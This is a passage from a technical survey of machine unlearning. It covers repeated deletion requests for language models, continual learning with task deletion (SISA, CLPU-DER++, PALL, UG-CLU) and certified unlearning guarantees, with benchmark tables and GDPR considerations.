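Renewal also creates a problem with personal data. If Mira Holt asks a provider to erase her records, the provider would have to keep them to unlearn them again every month, even though she asked for them to be deleted. Article 17 of the GDPR covers stored records as well as their effects on a model, so the provider would need a legal ground for keeping hers. If the removal targets a dangerous capability instead, the provider would have to store a collection of dangerous text securely.

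Keeping less than the full records helps only partly. A filter that searches new data for Holt still needs her name, and paraphrases of her records contain the same facts. A provider using MSA could save the weight difference $\theta_1-\theta_0$ instead of the text, but adding it back to the old checkpoint recreates a model trained on her records. NULLs needs only a source's identifier to keep that source switched off, but for an article about Holt the identifier may well be her name.

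## Handling deletion requests that keep arriving

A provider that has removed Mira Holt's records will soon have to remove someone else's. Continual unlearning handles these requests one after another on the same model, so each run starts from weights that earlier runs have changed. Even with no new training in between, small losses of utility can add up, and a later removal can interfere with an earlier one.

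### How losses accumulate

If each request reduces the model's remaining utility by a fraction $q$, the fraction left after $k$ requests is $(1-q)^k$. A single loss of 2 per cent is easy to overlook, but at that rate about 60 per cent remains after 25 requests and 13 per cent after 100. These numbers are only an illustration, and the formula assumes that all losses are the same size and that nothing repairs them.

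MUSE included an early test of successive deletion requests in 2024. Lee and colleagues divided 3.3 million tokens of news articles into four parts and made Llama 2 forget them one after another, using gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both with a retain term. Utility tended to fall considerably as the requests went on. Only the results for the versions with a retain term help much in judging how damage accumulates, because in the main test the plain versions had no utility left after a single forget set about the size of one of the four parts.

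In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer series of 100 requests, each covering seven invented people whose details the models had learned from images of medical reports and employment contracts. The table gives the accuracy (%) of one of the two models, Qwen2-VL-7B, on image questions about people it was supposed to remember. KL-Min is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set, and MMUnlearner is a method designed for models that read images.

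| Method | After 1 request | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 88.9 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 81.8 | 71.6 | 60.0 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| KL-Min | 82.0 | 79.3 | 43.8 | 13.8 | – |
| MMUnlearner | 75.5 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 46.6 | 42.7 |

Plain gradient ascent and NPO broke down so early that neither had a valid result at the tenth request. With a retain term, gradient ascent lost about 1.9 per cent of its accuracy per request over the first 20, close to the illustration, but only about 0.3 per cent per request over the next 80. A constant rate of loss therefore fits the first 20 requests better than it fits all 100.

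A general benchmark can miss most of this damage. After 50 requests, the KL-Min model answered only 13.8 per cent of the questions about retained people correctly, but its score on VQAv2, a broad test of questions about pictures, had fallen from 76.8 before unlearning to 70.3.

Earlier removals also weakened. After every ten requests, Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy $A_b$ on the people removed so far, and defined the rebound as

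$$\max(0,\;A_b-A_{b-1}).$$

MMUnlearner's average rebound was 1.95 percentage points over the first 50 requests and 5.45 over all 100, while KL-Min's rose from 0.87 to 2.61. This measure probably overstates how much removed information returns, because it counts every rise in accuracy and ignores every fall. The group of removed people also grows with each batch, so accuracy can rise because the latest removals were less thorough. A low rebound can also mean that the model is too damaged to reveal much. MANU, a method that prunes neurons, averaged only 0.34, but its written answers scored about 0.45 out of 2 for fluency.

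### Why related requests can cost more

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (ICML 2025), Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues describe one reason losses might grow from one request to the next. Suppose two people have written similar posts on the same technical blog. Removing the first person's posts also makes the model partly forget the second person's. When the second person also asks for deletion, an unlearning run of the usual strength removes too much. The researchers call this cascading degradation.

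A small classifier shows the mechanism. It gives probability $p=\sigma(x\cdot\theta)$ to the correct answer for an input $x$, and one step of gradient ascent changes its weights by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,(1-p)\,x.$$

At $p=0.9$, the factor $1-p$ is 0.1. If an earlier removal has lowered $p$ to 0.5, the factor is 0.5 and the step is five times as long. Gradient ascent therefore moves the weights furthest when the model has already forgotten much of the data.

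Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a general version for two forget sets of $n$ examples each, where every example in one set has a close counterpart with the same label in the other. After $T$ steps on the second set, the changes in the weights satisfy

$$\|\Delta\theta_{\text{after the first set}}\|>\|\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}}\|+TC\sqrt{n},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the data, and the norm measures how much a change in the weights alters the classifier's scores on the examples. The proof covers only this classifier and plain gradient ascent, and a larger change in the weights does not have to mean a larger loss of utility. NPO's shrinking multiplier should counteract the effect, but if the provider makes a new frozen copy for every request, the multiplier starts at 1 each time and this protection is lost.

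Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in language models. The researchers made Phi-1.5 forget five groups of four TOFU authors, one group at a time, using NPO with a retain term. The utility score fell from 0.524 to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and finally 0.184. The five requests reduced the remaining utility by 8, 7, 15, 19 and 40 per cent. If each had reduced it by 8 per cent, the final score would have been about 0.35. The losses grew even though the researchers halved the learning rate after each request. The overlap with the removed answers changed little, from 0.38 after the first request to 0.32 after the last.

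Two other results suggest that the similarity between requests contributed to the damage, though the model may also have become so fragile that any further request would have hurt it. Llama 2 lost less utility when the requests switched from news articles to a Harry Potter book than when they covered one Harry Potter book after another, and under the comparison methods its utility dropped sharply when the requests returned to news. The model had also partly forgotten later groups of TOFU authors before the requests to remove them arrived. An experiment that varied only the similarity of the requests would still be useful, since news and novels differ in other ways too.

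For a provider, the simplest precaution is to measure how well the model remembers the data before each run, and to stop at a chosen level of forgetting instead of after a fixed number of steps. The researchers' own method, ALKN, automates part of this. It builds on the task-vector method, but when it fine-tunes the copy of the model on the forget set, it multiplies the loss on each token by

$$\sigma\big(10\,(p-1)\big),$$

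where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token before the run. The factor is 0.5 for a token that the model predicted with certainty and about 0.007 for one with a probability of 0.5, so partly forgotten tokens contribute very little.

ALKN also concentrates each request's updates on weights that earlier requests changed less. It trains all the weights at the start of each run, reduces this to 30 per cent by the end, and uses a lower learning rate for weights that earlier requests changed heavily. In the Phi-1.5 test it finished with a utility of 0.453, or 87 per cent of the original score. This does not match the paper's introduction, which gives a figure of over 95 per cent. Without the adjustment for partly forgotten tokens, utility ended at 0.335.

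### Adapting each run to the request

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents FIT, a three-stage system that adapts both the data and the method to each request.

FIT first looks for text that earlier requests covered. It cuts the new request into chunks and uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to compare each chunk with earlier requests. Similar sentences can contain different private facts, as in "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob". So FIT computes the model's loss on the request with and without each similar chunk, and drops the chunk only if the difference is small.

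Next, FIT chooses an unlearning method based on how sensitive the model's loss on the request is to small changes in the input. If sensitivity is low, FIT trains on random labels, an aggressive method. It uses NPO if sensitivity is medium, and NPO with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set if sensitivity is high.

Finally, it switches off one layer at a time, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and then trains only the 25 per cent of layers with the largest effects. In a 32-layer model, this means training eight layers, and finding them takes 32 extra evaluations of the request.

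Xu and colleagues tested FIT on series of up to 300 requests, where earlier work had usually stopped before ten. The texts were synthetic and covered personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content. There were only 600 in total, including those to keep, so each request must have been very small. The researchers compared every unlearned model with one that they had fine-tuned without the forget set. If $F$ is the unlearned model's score on the forget set and $F^*$ the comparison model's, the forgetting score is

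$$\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F^*}-1\right|\right).$$

With $F^*=0.30$, models at 0.24 and 0.36 both score 0.8, so the score penalizes forgetting too much and forgetting too little equally. The utility score applies the same formula to the retain set. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. O3, one of the comparison methods, stores its deletions in a separate set of added weights.

| Method | Forgetting, 60 requests | Utility, 60 | Forgetting, 300 requests | Utility, 300 | MMLU, 300 |
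|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO with penalty | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2 |
| O3 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.63 | – |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 |

The comparison model scored 66.0 on MMLU, so FIT preserved general knowledge very well. After 60 requests, FIT beat ALKN but not O3. It trailed both after 120 and led both only from 180 onwards. Scores also do not always fall as requests accumulate. The utility score for gradient ascent with a retain term rose from 0.01 after 60 requests to 0.48 after 300, presumably because the retain steps kept repairing the model. This is another reason not to take the compounding formula too literally.

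In the ablation, filtering contributed least. Without it, FIT scored 0.66 for forgetting and 0.63 for utility after 300 requests. Training all the layers lowered the scores to 0.40 and 0.48, and using a single unlearning method lowered them to 0.14 and 0.07. The last drop may exaggerate the value of switching methods, since NPO with the penalty did far better on its own. A provider might get much of the benefit of switching by always using a cautious method.

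FIT's filter also compares new requests with old ones, so the provider must keep the earlier requests, or at least their embeddings. This raises the same privacy problem as storing Holt's records to unlearn them again.

### Projecting updates away from earlier removals

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, treat a finished removal as something that later requests should not change in either direction. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the forgetting loss for request $i$ and $\theta_i$ the weights at the end of that request. For all later weights $\theta$, they want

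$$|\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i)|\le\epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is a small tolerance. If the loss rises, some of the removed knowledge may be returning. If it falls further, the model is forgetting more than the request required, which can cost utility. To first order, a small change $\Delta\theta$ leaves the loss where it is if

$$g_i\cdot\Delta\theta=0,$$

with $g_i$ for the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_i$.

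The difficulty is that a provider cannot recompute $g_i$ once it has deleted the data for request $i$. The researchers' method, Continual Orthogonal Projection or COP, gets around this with a stricter condition. A layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $\Delta W\,x=0$ for every input that the earlier forget sets produced at that layer, the layer's response to those inputs stays the same, and the first-order condition holds as well. After each request, COP stores the main directions of these inputs as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then changes every later gradient $G$ to

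$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^\top).$$

For instance, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with a stored direction of $(0.6,0.8)$ and a new gradient of $(1,2)$. The projected gradient is $(-0.32,0.24)$, and its dot product with the stored direction is zero. COP also projects the gradient of the retain loss, because a step meant to repair utility could otherwise restore something the model had unlearned.

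The researchers added COP to four unlearning methods, each with a retain term, and removed ten TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over five requests. Before unlearning, the model had a utility score of 0.599 and an extraction strength of 0.73. Extraction strength measures how easily the answers to be removed can be drawn out of the model.

| Method | Utility without COP | Utility with COP | Extraction without COP | Extraction with COP |
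|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

COP rescued the two methods that collapsed and modestly improved the other two. In a test with real people, whom a 3-billion-weight model had learned about in pretraining, SimNPO's final utility rose from 0.620 to 0.720. NPO's hardly changed (0.603 and 0.605), but the model forgot more thoroughly with COP. Each result comes from a single run of five requests, and Belieni and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

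The exact guarantee does not hold in these experiments because it requires the final weight change to satisfy the condition, and AdamW rescaled the gradients after the projection. The same problem arises when a developer projects gradients during fine-tuning. COP also stores only some of the directions, and it does not protect against paraphrases whose inputs lie outside them.

More fundamentally, the model eventually runs out of free directions. The experiments allowed each request up to 256 new directions per layer. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, eight requests that used the full allowance would take up every direction, and the layer could no longer change. Storing fewer directions per request leaves room for more requests but protects each removal less well. A provider with hundreds of requests a year could probably use COP sensibly only by processing them in large batches or storing far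 fewer directions per request.

COP keeps directions computed from the deleted text instead of the text itself, which is an advantage over FIT. Nobody has tested how much those directions might reveal about a person.

These methods are hard to rank because their results vary so much from one team's tests to another's. ALKN kept 87 per cent of Phi-1.5's utility in its creators' test. In Belieni and colleagues' test of COP on the 1-billion-weight Llama, ALKN's utility fell to 0.018 after three requests and 0.004 after five, although they say they tuned every method for the best trade-off. Yet Xu and colleagues found that ALKN still scored 0.62 for utility after 300 requests. The models, request sizes and settings all differed. A provider should therefore test a method on its own model, with a series of requests at least as long as the one it expects.

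### Blocking answers without deleting anything

O3 freezes the main model's weights, so damage from repeated unlearning cannot build up in them, and trains a separate LoRA adapter to do the forgetting. For each question, a detector estimates how closely it resembles the forget data, and the system applies the adapter more strongly when the resemblance is closer.

The outcome depends on the detector. In the TOFU test above, O3 kept almost all of the model's utility (0.576 out of 0.599), but extraction strength was still 0.36, compared with 0.05 for NPO with COP. Belieni and colleagues think the detector missed many questions about the removed authors and sent them to the unchanged model. On real people, O3 forgot well, but its utility dropped to 0.062.

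Belieni and colleagues briefly describe CURaTE, which stores deletion requests, compares each incoming question with them using sentence embeddings, and refuses to answer if the match is close enough. It does not train any weights for forgetting.

Both systems block or alter the original model's answers but leave the information in its weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can leave out the adapter or the refusal rule and query the model directly, so these methods offer no protection for an open-weight release. They may also fall short of what people who request erasure are entitled to. CURaTE even has to keep a record of each request for as long as the block is in place.

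Errors can accumulate outside the weights too. Suppose the rule stored for each request wrongly blocks one ordinary question in 10,000, independently of the others. After 1,000 requests, the system would refuse about 9.5 per cent of ordinary questions. The provider could fix this by removing or adjusting the faulty rules, which is much easier than repairing damaged weights.

### Collecting requests into batches

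A provider can also run unlearning less often by batching deletion requests. This saves computation, and each release needs only one round of testing. Batching should also weaken the cascade, because unlearning for all the related records in a batch starts from the same model, before any of them has been partly forgotten. This is a reason to group similar requests, such as those from users of the same website.

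Batching does not make large deletions free. Lee and colleagues also enlarged a single forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and utility fell as the set grew. A simple model of the cost therefore needs a loss $f$ for each run and a loss $v$ for each request. After $B$ runs that cover $R$ requests, the share of utility left is

$$(1-f)^B(1-v)^R.$$

Batching reduces $B$ but not $R$, so it helps most when each run does a lot of damage regardless of its size.

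Suppose a provider receives 100 requests at random times over 300 days, and needs five days to unlearn a batch, test the model and release it. Suppose also that each run lowers utility by 1 per cent, plus 0.1 per cent for each request. These rates are invented, and a provider would have to measure the real ones in its own tests.

| Schedule | Runs | Average wait | Longest wait | Utility left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
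| Each request at once | 100 | 5 days | 5 days | 33% |
| Every 15 days | 20 | 12.5 days | 20 days | 74% |
| Every 25 days | 12 | 17.5 days | 30 days | 80% |
| Every 30 days | 10 | 20 days | 35 days | 82% |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 155 days | 305 days | 90% |

Moving to a 15-day cycle gives most of the benefit. Going from 25 to 30 days saves only two more points of utility, and a request that arrives just after the cut-off would then wait 35 days, longer than the month that Article 12 of the GDPR normally allows. A 30-day cycle is therefore too slow unless the provider can unlearn and test almost instantly. Even a 25-day cycle leaves no room for a failed run. The law also requires erasure "without undue delay", and a regulator might not accept waiting until the last permitted day to save computation.

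In this example, the 15-day cycle seems the best compromise. It leaves ten days to repeat a run that fails its tests, though utility is six points lower than with the 25-day cycle. A batch schedule also limits the damage from people who try to ruin the model by filing many requests, a threat that Xu and colleagues consider.

The drawback is that users can still get the information from the old version until the new one is released. An average wait of 12.5 days may be acceptable for an old blog post but not for the address of someone in hiding. The provider could process urgent requests separately, though each would reduce utility by about another 1 per cent under these assumptions. It could also block answers about every requester from the day the request arrives and lift the block once a tested version without the data is in service. A refusal rule suits this temporary role because it takes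 effect quickly and the provider can discard the stored request afterwards.

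## Learning new tasks and deleting old ones in the same sequence

A provider usually teaches its model something new between deletion requests. Researchers in continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, have built systems that accept requests to learn and to forget in any order. These researchers generally assume that only a small sample of a task's data remains once the model has learned the task.

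Suppose a hospital group trains a model to classify chest X-rays (task A). A partner clinic lends the group skin photographs on a trial basis (task B), and the group later adds its own eye scans (task C). Then the clinic withdraws. The model has to learn A, learn B provisionally, learn C, and then forget B.

Deleting task B is difficult because what the model learns from task C may depend on B. Suppose the model's prediction for C is the sum of two weights, $b$ and $c$, which both start at 0. Training on B sets $b$ to 2, and $b$ is then frozen. If the right answer for C is 5, training on C sets $c$ to 3. Resetting $b$ to 0 removes B's own weight, but $c$ is still 3. It would have been 5 without B, so anyone who knows the right answer can work out that $b$ used to be 2.

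### Checkpoints and separate shards

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and divides every shard into slices. Training adds the slices one at a time and saves the weights before each addition. If the hospital group puts all three tasks in one shard, the model trains on A, then on A and B, then on all three. To make the model forget B, the provider goes back to the checkpoint from before B's slice and retrains from there, as *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) explains. C no longer depends on B, because the model relearns C from weights that were never trained on B.

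Retraining from a checkpoint may not save much computation. If the tasks are the same size and training time grows with the amount of data, retraining on A and C from the checkpoint takes two units, while starting from scratch takes three. If B had come last, the provider would only have to load the previous checkpoint. When the provider can choose the order, it therefore helps to put the data that people are most likely to withdraw in the last slice.

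The group could also give each task its own shard and forget B by discarding B's model. The shard models exchange no information, so C cannot depend on B, but it cannot benefit from A either. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs help, such as transfer learning, on complex ones. With transfer learning, every shard model could start from the same pretrained network, but retraining a shard would not remove any data used to train that network.

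Individual records are harder to isolate than whole tasks. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that retraining takes a lot of computation when requests affect several shards at once. If ten requests each delete a record from a randomly chosen shard out of ten, an average of $10(1-0.9^{10}) \approx 6.5$ shards need retraining. Batching requests therefore saves less computation with SISA than with methods that run once on the whole model.

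SISA also needs the remaining data, so *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025) rules it out for continual learning. A hospital that keeps its own scans could still use SISA.

### A separate network for each provisional task

Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, let the user decide whether the model should learn a task permanently or provisionally. Their system, CLPU-DER++, handles the hospital's sequence like this:

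- To learn A, it trains the main network on A.
- To learn B provisionally, it copies the main network and trains the copy on B.
- To learn C, it trains the main network, which has never seen B.
- To forget B, it deletes the copy and the stored examples from B.

If the clinic had let the group keep B, the system would instead have distilled the copy into the main network.

The main network avoids catastrophic forgetting with DER++, an existing continual-learning method that rehearses a replay buffer, a small sample of earlier examples stored with the network's outputs for them. Liu and colleagues' printed algorithm rehearses examples from every task that the user has not deleted, including provisional ones. Followed literally, it would train the main network on B's examples while learning C, and deleting the copy would not undo that. Their written description of merging mentions only tasks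 that the user has confirmed, and their results suggest that the experiments did keep provisional data out of the main network. Anyone who implements the method should make sure that their version does too.

B can build on A because its copy starts from the main network's weights. When Liu and colleagues started the copies from random weights instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 63.90 to 61.51 per cent. C can benefit from B only if the user confirms B first.

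The experiments tested the system with eight requests covering five tasks, two of which it had to forget. The tasks used either handwritten digits, with shuffled pixels or rotated images, or photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experiments also compared the outputs of models that had learned and deleted a task with those of models that had never learned it. The in-range rate is the share of these pairs whose outputs differ no more than those of two models that never learned the task can. In the table, DER++ forgets by training towards random answers on the deleted task.

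| Test | Accuracy: CLPU-DER++ | DER++ | Separate models | In-range rate: CLPU-DER++ | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 93.48 | 93.88 | 95.59 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Rotated digits | 95.37 | 95.94 | 95.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.12 | 91.26 | 91.84 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.90 | 66.66 | 63.86 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

DER++ was slightly more accurate on the remaining tasks, but in three of the four tests every comparison could reveal the deletion. A model that has learned A and C but not B may still do a little better than chance on B, so random answers on B suggest that someone has tampered with the model.

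The main drawback of CLPU-DER++ is that it needs a full extra network for every provisional task. A permanent task also has to stay permanent, which suits the clinic's trial but not personal data, since people can withdraw consent at any time. A provider would have to treat all personal data as provisional, and Özdenizci and colleagues note that the system then amounts to training an independent model for each task.

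### One network with separate weights for each task

PALL, the method that Özdenizci and colleagues propose, keeps all the tasks in one network of fixed size and lets the user delete any of them. Each task uses a small share of the weights in each layer, such as 10 per cent, and a mask records which ones. A new task can use weights that earlier tasks trained, but the system trains only weights that no earlier task uses. Afterwards, it resets any of these that the new task did not select.

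To forget B, PALL sets the weights that B trained to new random values and deletes B's mask and stored examples. If C was using some of those weights, PALL retrains just the shared ones, usually for 50 steps, on stored examples from C. In the experiments, this retraining involved only 1 to 4 per cent of all weights. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 72.35 per cent with the retraining and 70.24 per cent without it.

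Özdenizci and colleagues describe the deletion as exact because no remaining weight has trained on B's data. But that isn't enough under the usual definition, which requires the model to have the same distribution as one that never learned B. C's own weights, its mask and the outputs stored with its examples all adapted to B's weights while those were in place. In the two-weight example, $c$ is still 3 after the reset, and retraining $b$ until the prediction is right again brings $b$ back to 2, the value that B gave it.

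The researchers checked whether the retrained weights returned to their old values. The average absolute difference ranged from 0.0019 to 0.0214 across networks, which they took as evidence that the weights had not returned. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much the same weights would differ if they had never depended on B.

One way to close the gap is to stop later tasks from using earlier tasks' weights. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, this lowered accuracy from 72.07 to 71.19 per cent with 40 tasks, and from 85.89 to 83.75 with 100. The loss is modest, deletion is much cleaner, and the system no longer needs a replay buffer. A smaller step is to store C's examples with their labels but without the network's outputs. With a buffer of 500 examples, this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 72.35 to 71.98 per cent, but C's weights and mask would still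 depend on B.

The table compares standard PALL with a separate full network for each task, after three deletions. Sizes exclude the replay buffer and apply when all tasks are in use.

| Dataset | Tasks | PALL accuracy | Separate models | PALL size (MB) | Separate models (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.34 | 95.19 | 49 | 213 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 72.35 | 73.22 | 107 | 813 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 62.14 | 61.69 | 34 | 413 |
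| TinyImageNet | 100 | 85.89 | 86.80 | 90 | 2,063 |

PALL saves so much space because a mask needs one bit per weight, while a full copy needs 32. However, its accuracy drops as deletions accumulate. With 100 tasks and 50 deletions, it scored 81.36 per cent and separate models scored 86.93, so the gap had grown from about 1 point to more than 5. Learning can also be slow. One pass through the data took 33.1 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 3.2 for ordinary training, though the difference was small on the TinyImageNet network. Forgetting took between 1 and 3 seconds.

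PALL can delete only whole tasks. If one patient at the clinic withdrew, the group would have to drop all of B.

### Two teachers and a purged buffer

Other systems share the same weights across all tasks and forget only approximately. *A Unified Framework for Continual Learning and Unlearning* (Chatterjee, Chundawat and colleagues, 2024) uses distillation for both learning and forgetting.

When the model learns task C, a student network trains on C's data and on a replay buffer from earlier tasks. It also imitates a teacher network on the buffered examples, most closely where the teacher is confident of the right answer. Further loss terms keep the two networks' internal representations similar. The weights of the teacher, the model users eventually get, occasionally move slightly towards the student's.

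To forget B, the student gets another teacher that has never learned B. It minimises

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{keep}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})+\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{forget}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. The weight $\omega$ is high for examples from B, so that the student copies the teacher that doesn't know them, and low for buffered examples of the other tasks. The system then purges B from the buffer. Otherwise, the next learning request would rehearse B's examples and teach the student B again.

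Purging the buffer does not remove B's influence on C. The learning teacher was trained on B before C, so its predictions for eye scans may still carry traces of the skin photographs. The student imitates the teacher on C's examples, so the method tries to preserve C as it was before the model unlearned B.

One CIFAR-10 test contains the hospital's sequence. The model learned four tasks of two classes each, forgot task 2, forgot task 4 and then learned task 5. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on the first three tasks with a buffer of 200 or 5,120 images.

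| After this step | Task 1 (200) | Task 2 (200) | Task 3 (200) | Task 1 (5,120) | Task 2 (5,120) | Task 3 (5,120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn tasks 1 to 4 | 74.8 | 30.8 | 59.3 | 98.3 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Forget task 2 | 80.1 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 99.0 | 16.2 | 94.3 |
| Forget task 4 | 79.5 | 0.2 | 96.1 | 99.2 | 16.4 | 97.3 |
| Learn task 5 | 29.5 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 0.2 | 95.6 |

The larger buffer preserved far more of the old tasks but made forgetting less complete, a trade-off that Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge. Performance on task 3 improved when the model forgot task 2, perhaps because the model had fewer classes to confuse and the forgetting step also rehearsed the other tasks. A model retrained without tasks 2 and 4 did better on task 1 at the end, scoring 48.8 per cent with the small buffer and 94.2 per cent with the large one.

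With the large buffer, the model fully forgot task 2 only after it learned task 5. Catastrophic forgetting alone may have caused this. An ordinary network that learned the tasks in sequence with no buffer scored 19.45 per cent across all ten classes, about what it would score if it remembered only the last two classes. In this setting, accuracy on any task outside the buffer tends to collapse once the model learns another task, so a low score after further learning is weak evidence that the forgetting step worked.

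The longest sequence had 13 requests: learn five classes one at a time, forget three and learn five more. With the large buffer, accuracy on one class was still 34.6 per cent after its deletion, and it rose to 47.2 per cent when the model forgot the next class. It then fell to 0.6 per cent when the model learned another class.

### One objective for learning, forgetting and keeping

*A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes UG-CLU, a method whose target is the model the provider would ideally have, one trained on everything learned so far except the deleted data. Each update tries to reduce the KL divergence between the current model's predictions and the ideal model's. The ideal model would have learned C without B, so this objective treats B's influence on C as an error, whereas imitating the old teacher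 does not.

Nobody has the ideal model, so the method derives an update direction from the data at hand. In outline, it is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,m\odot(a\,g_N-b\,g_F+g_R),$$

where $g_N$, $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the ordinary loss on the new data, the forget set and the retained data, for which the replay buffer stands in. The method adjusts the weights $a$ and $b$ as it goes. When the request is to learn C, there is no forgetting term, and when it is to forget B, there is no learning term. The mask $m$ restricts the update to the model weights that matter most for the request, and $\odot$ means that it applies to each weight separately.

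Huang and colleagues also measure the length of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions on the retained data, rather than by how far the weights move. Suppose the retained loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another, and the forgetting step points in the direction $(1,1)$. Dividing each component by its curvature gives $(0.01,1)$. To first order, the new step makes 50.5 per cent as much progress on forgetting, but the curvature term in the retained loss is only 1 per cent as large. Computing all these curvatures is impractical for a large network, so the method approximates their effect with two sets of weights, one fast and one slow. The correction can only protect what the buffer represents. If the buffer contains no scans of a rare eye disease, the method cannot detect that a step damages the model's ability to recognise it.

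UG-CLU can delete a class, a group of classes from different tasks or individual examples, so it could remove one patient from B without dropping the rest. Huang and colleagues built two benchmarks for such requests. They criticise CLPU-DER++ for deleting only whole tasks and for storage that grows "exponentially". The first criticism is fair, but CLPU-DER++ adds one extra network per provisional task, so its storage grows linearly.

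Both approximate methods also need examples from B at deletion time, either from the requester or from the provider's storage. CLPU-DER++ and PALL need only the identifier of the task to drop. This is an advantage of isolation for a clinic that wants its photographs back.

### From image classes to language models

The figures for CLPU-DER++, PALL and the two-teacher system all come from image classification. PALL's largest network had about 21 million weights, and Özdenizci and colleagues leave language tasks to future work. PALL also needs each input to be labelled with its task. A chatbot's users don't say which update their question concerns, so a provider would need a detector to choose the mask, and that detector could make the same kind of mistakes as O3's.

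Isolation might hurt performance less in a language model, because pretraining could already supply most of the knowledge B and C would otherwise share. A provider could then branch every provisional update from the same pretrained model, much as CLPU-DER++ copies its main network. With 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, a full copy takes 14 gigabytes and a PALL mask takes about 0.9. A LoRA adapter would usually be smaller than either. But users expect one model to incorporate every update. Once the provider merges a branch into the main model, it can no longer delete the update by discarding the branch.

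Rezaei and colleagues tested MSA in a similar sequence, in which a language model learned about TOFU's authors, trained on web text, and then had to forget some of the authors. Like SISA, MSA used a checkpoint from before the model saw the data to be forgotten, but it did not repeat the later training. What the model learned from the web text therefore still depended on weights shaped partly by data about the deleted authors.

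## Formal guarantees when data are both added and deleted

In the hospital example, what the model learned from eye scans could still carry traces of the withdrawn skin photographs. Isolating each task's weights avoids this only if no later task uses them. Certified unlearning instead limits such traces. After a deletion, the model's distribution must be within $(\epsilon,\delta)$ of that of a model never trained on the data, as measured by the same inequality that defines an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearner.

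### What a certificate covers

Certified methods usually move the weights close to where retraining would have put them, then add enough random noise to hide the remaining distance. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, use Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is an upper bound on that distance. With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.001$, $\sigma$ is about $3.8\Delta$. Every weight receives its own noise, so the total change has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ in a model with $d$ weights. For their logistic regression model, with 7,850 weights, that is about $335\Delta$. For a language model with a billion weights, it would be about $120{,}000\Delta$, so the certificate is affordable only if $\Delta$ is tiny.

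A certificate can also be too loose to guarantee much. Qiao and colleagues certified the logistic regression model at $\epsilon=1$ and lost only 0.25 points of accuracy compared with retraining. For a small image network, they used $\epsilon=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, which rules out almost nothing because $e^{100}$ is about $2.7\times10^{43}$.

A certificate survives further training in the simplest case, where the unlearned and retrained models go through the same training on the same new data. Their distributions then cannot become easier to tell apart. This property, called post-processing, would limit re-emergence to roughly the level seen in a retrained control. The guarantee fails if the later training also uses something that still carries the deleted record's influence, such as momentum or a replay buffer.

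The certificate also covers only the deletions made so far. The next deletion needs its own bound $\Delta$, which many methods calculate by assuming that the model is at the minimum of its training loss. Qiao and colleagues point out that a model trained on changing data may never reach that minimum. The privacy losses from successive deletions add up. Deletion capacity is the number of records a provider can delete before the certificate or the model's accuracy falls below a chosen standard. Sekhari and colleagues introduced this measure in 2021 for models trained once on a fixed dataset.

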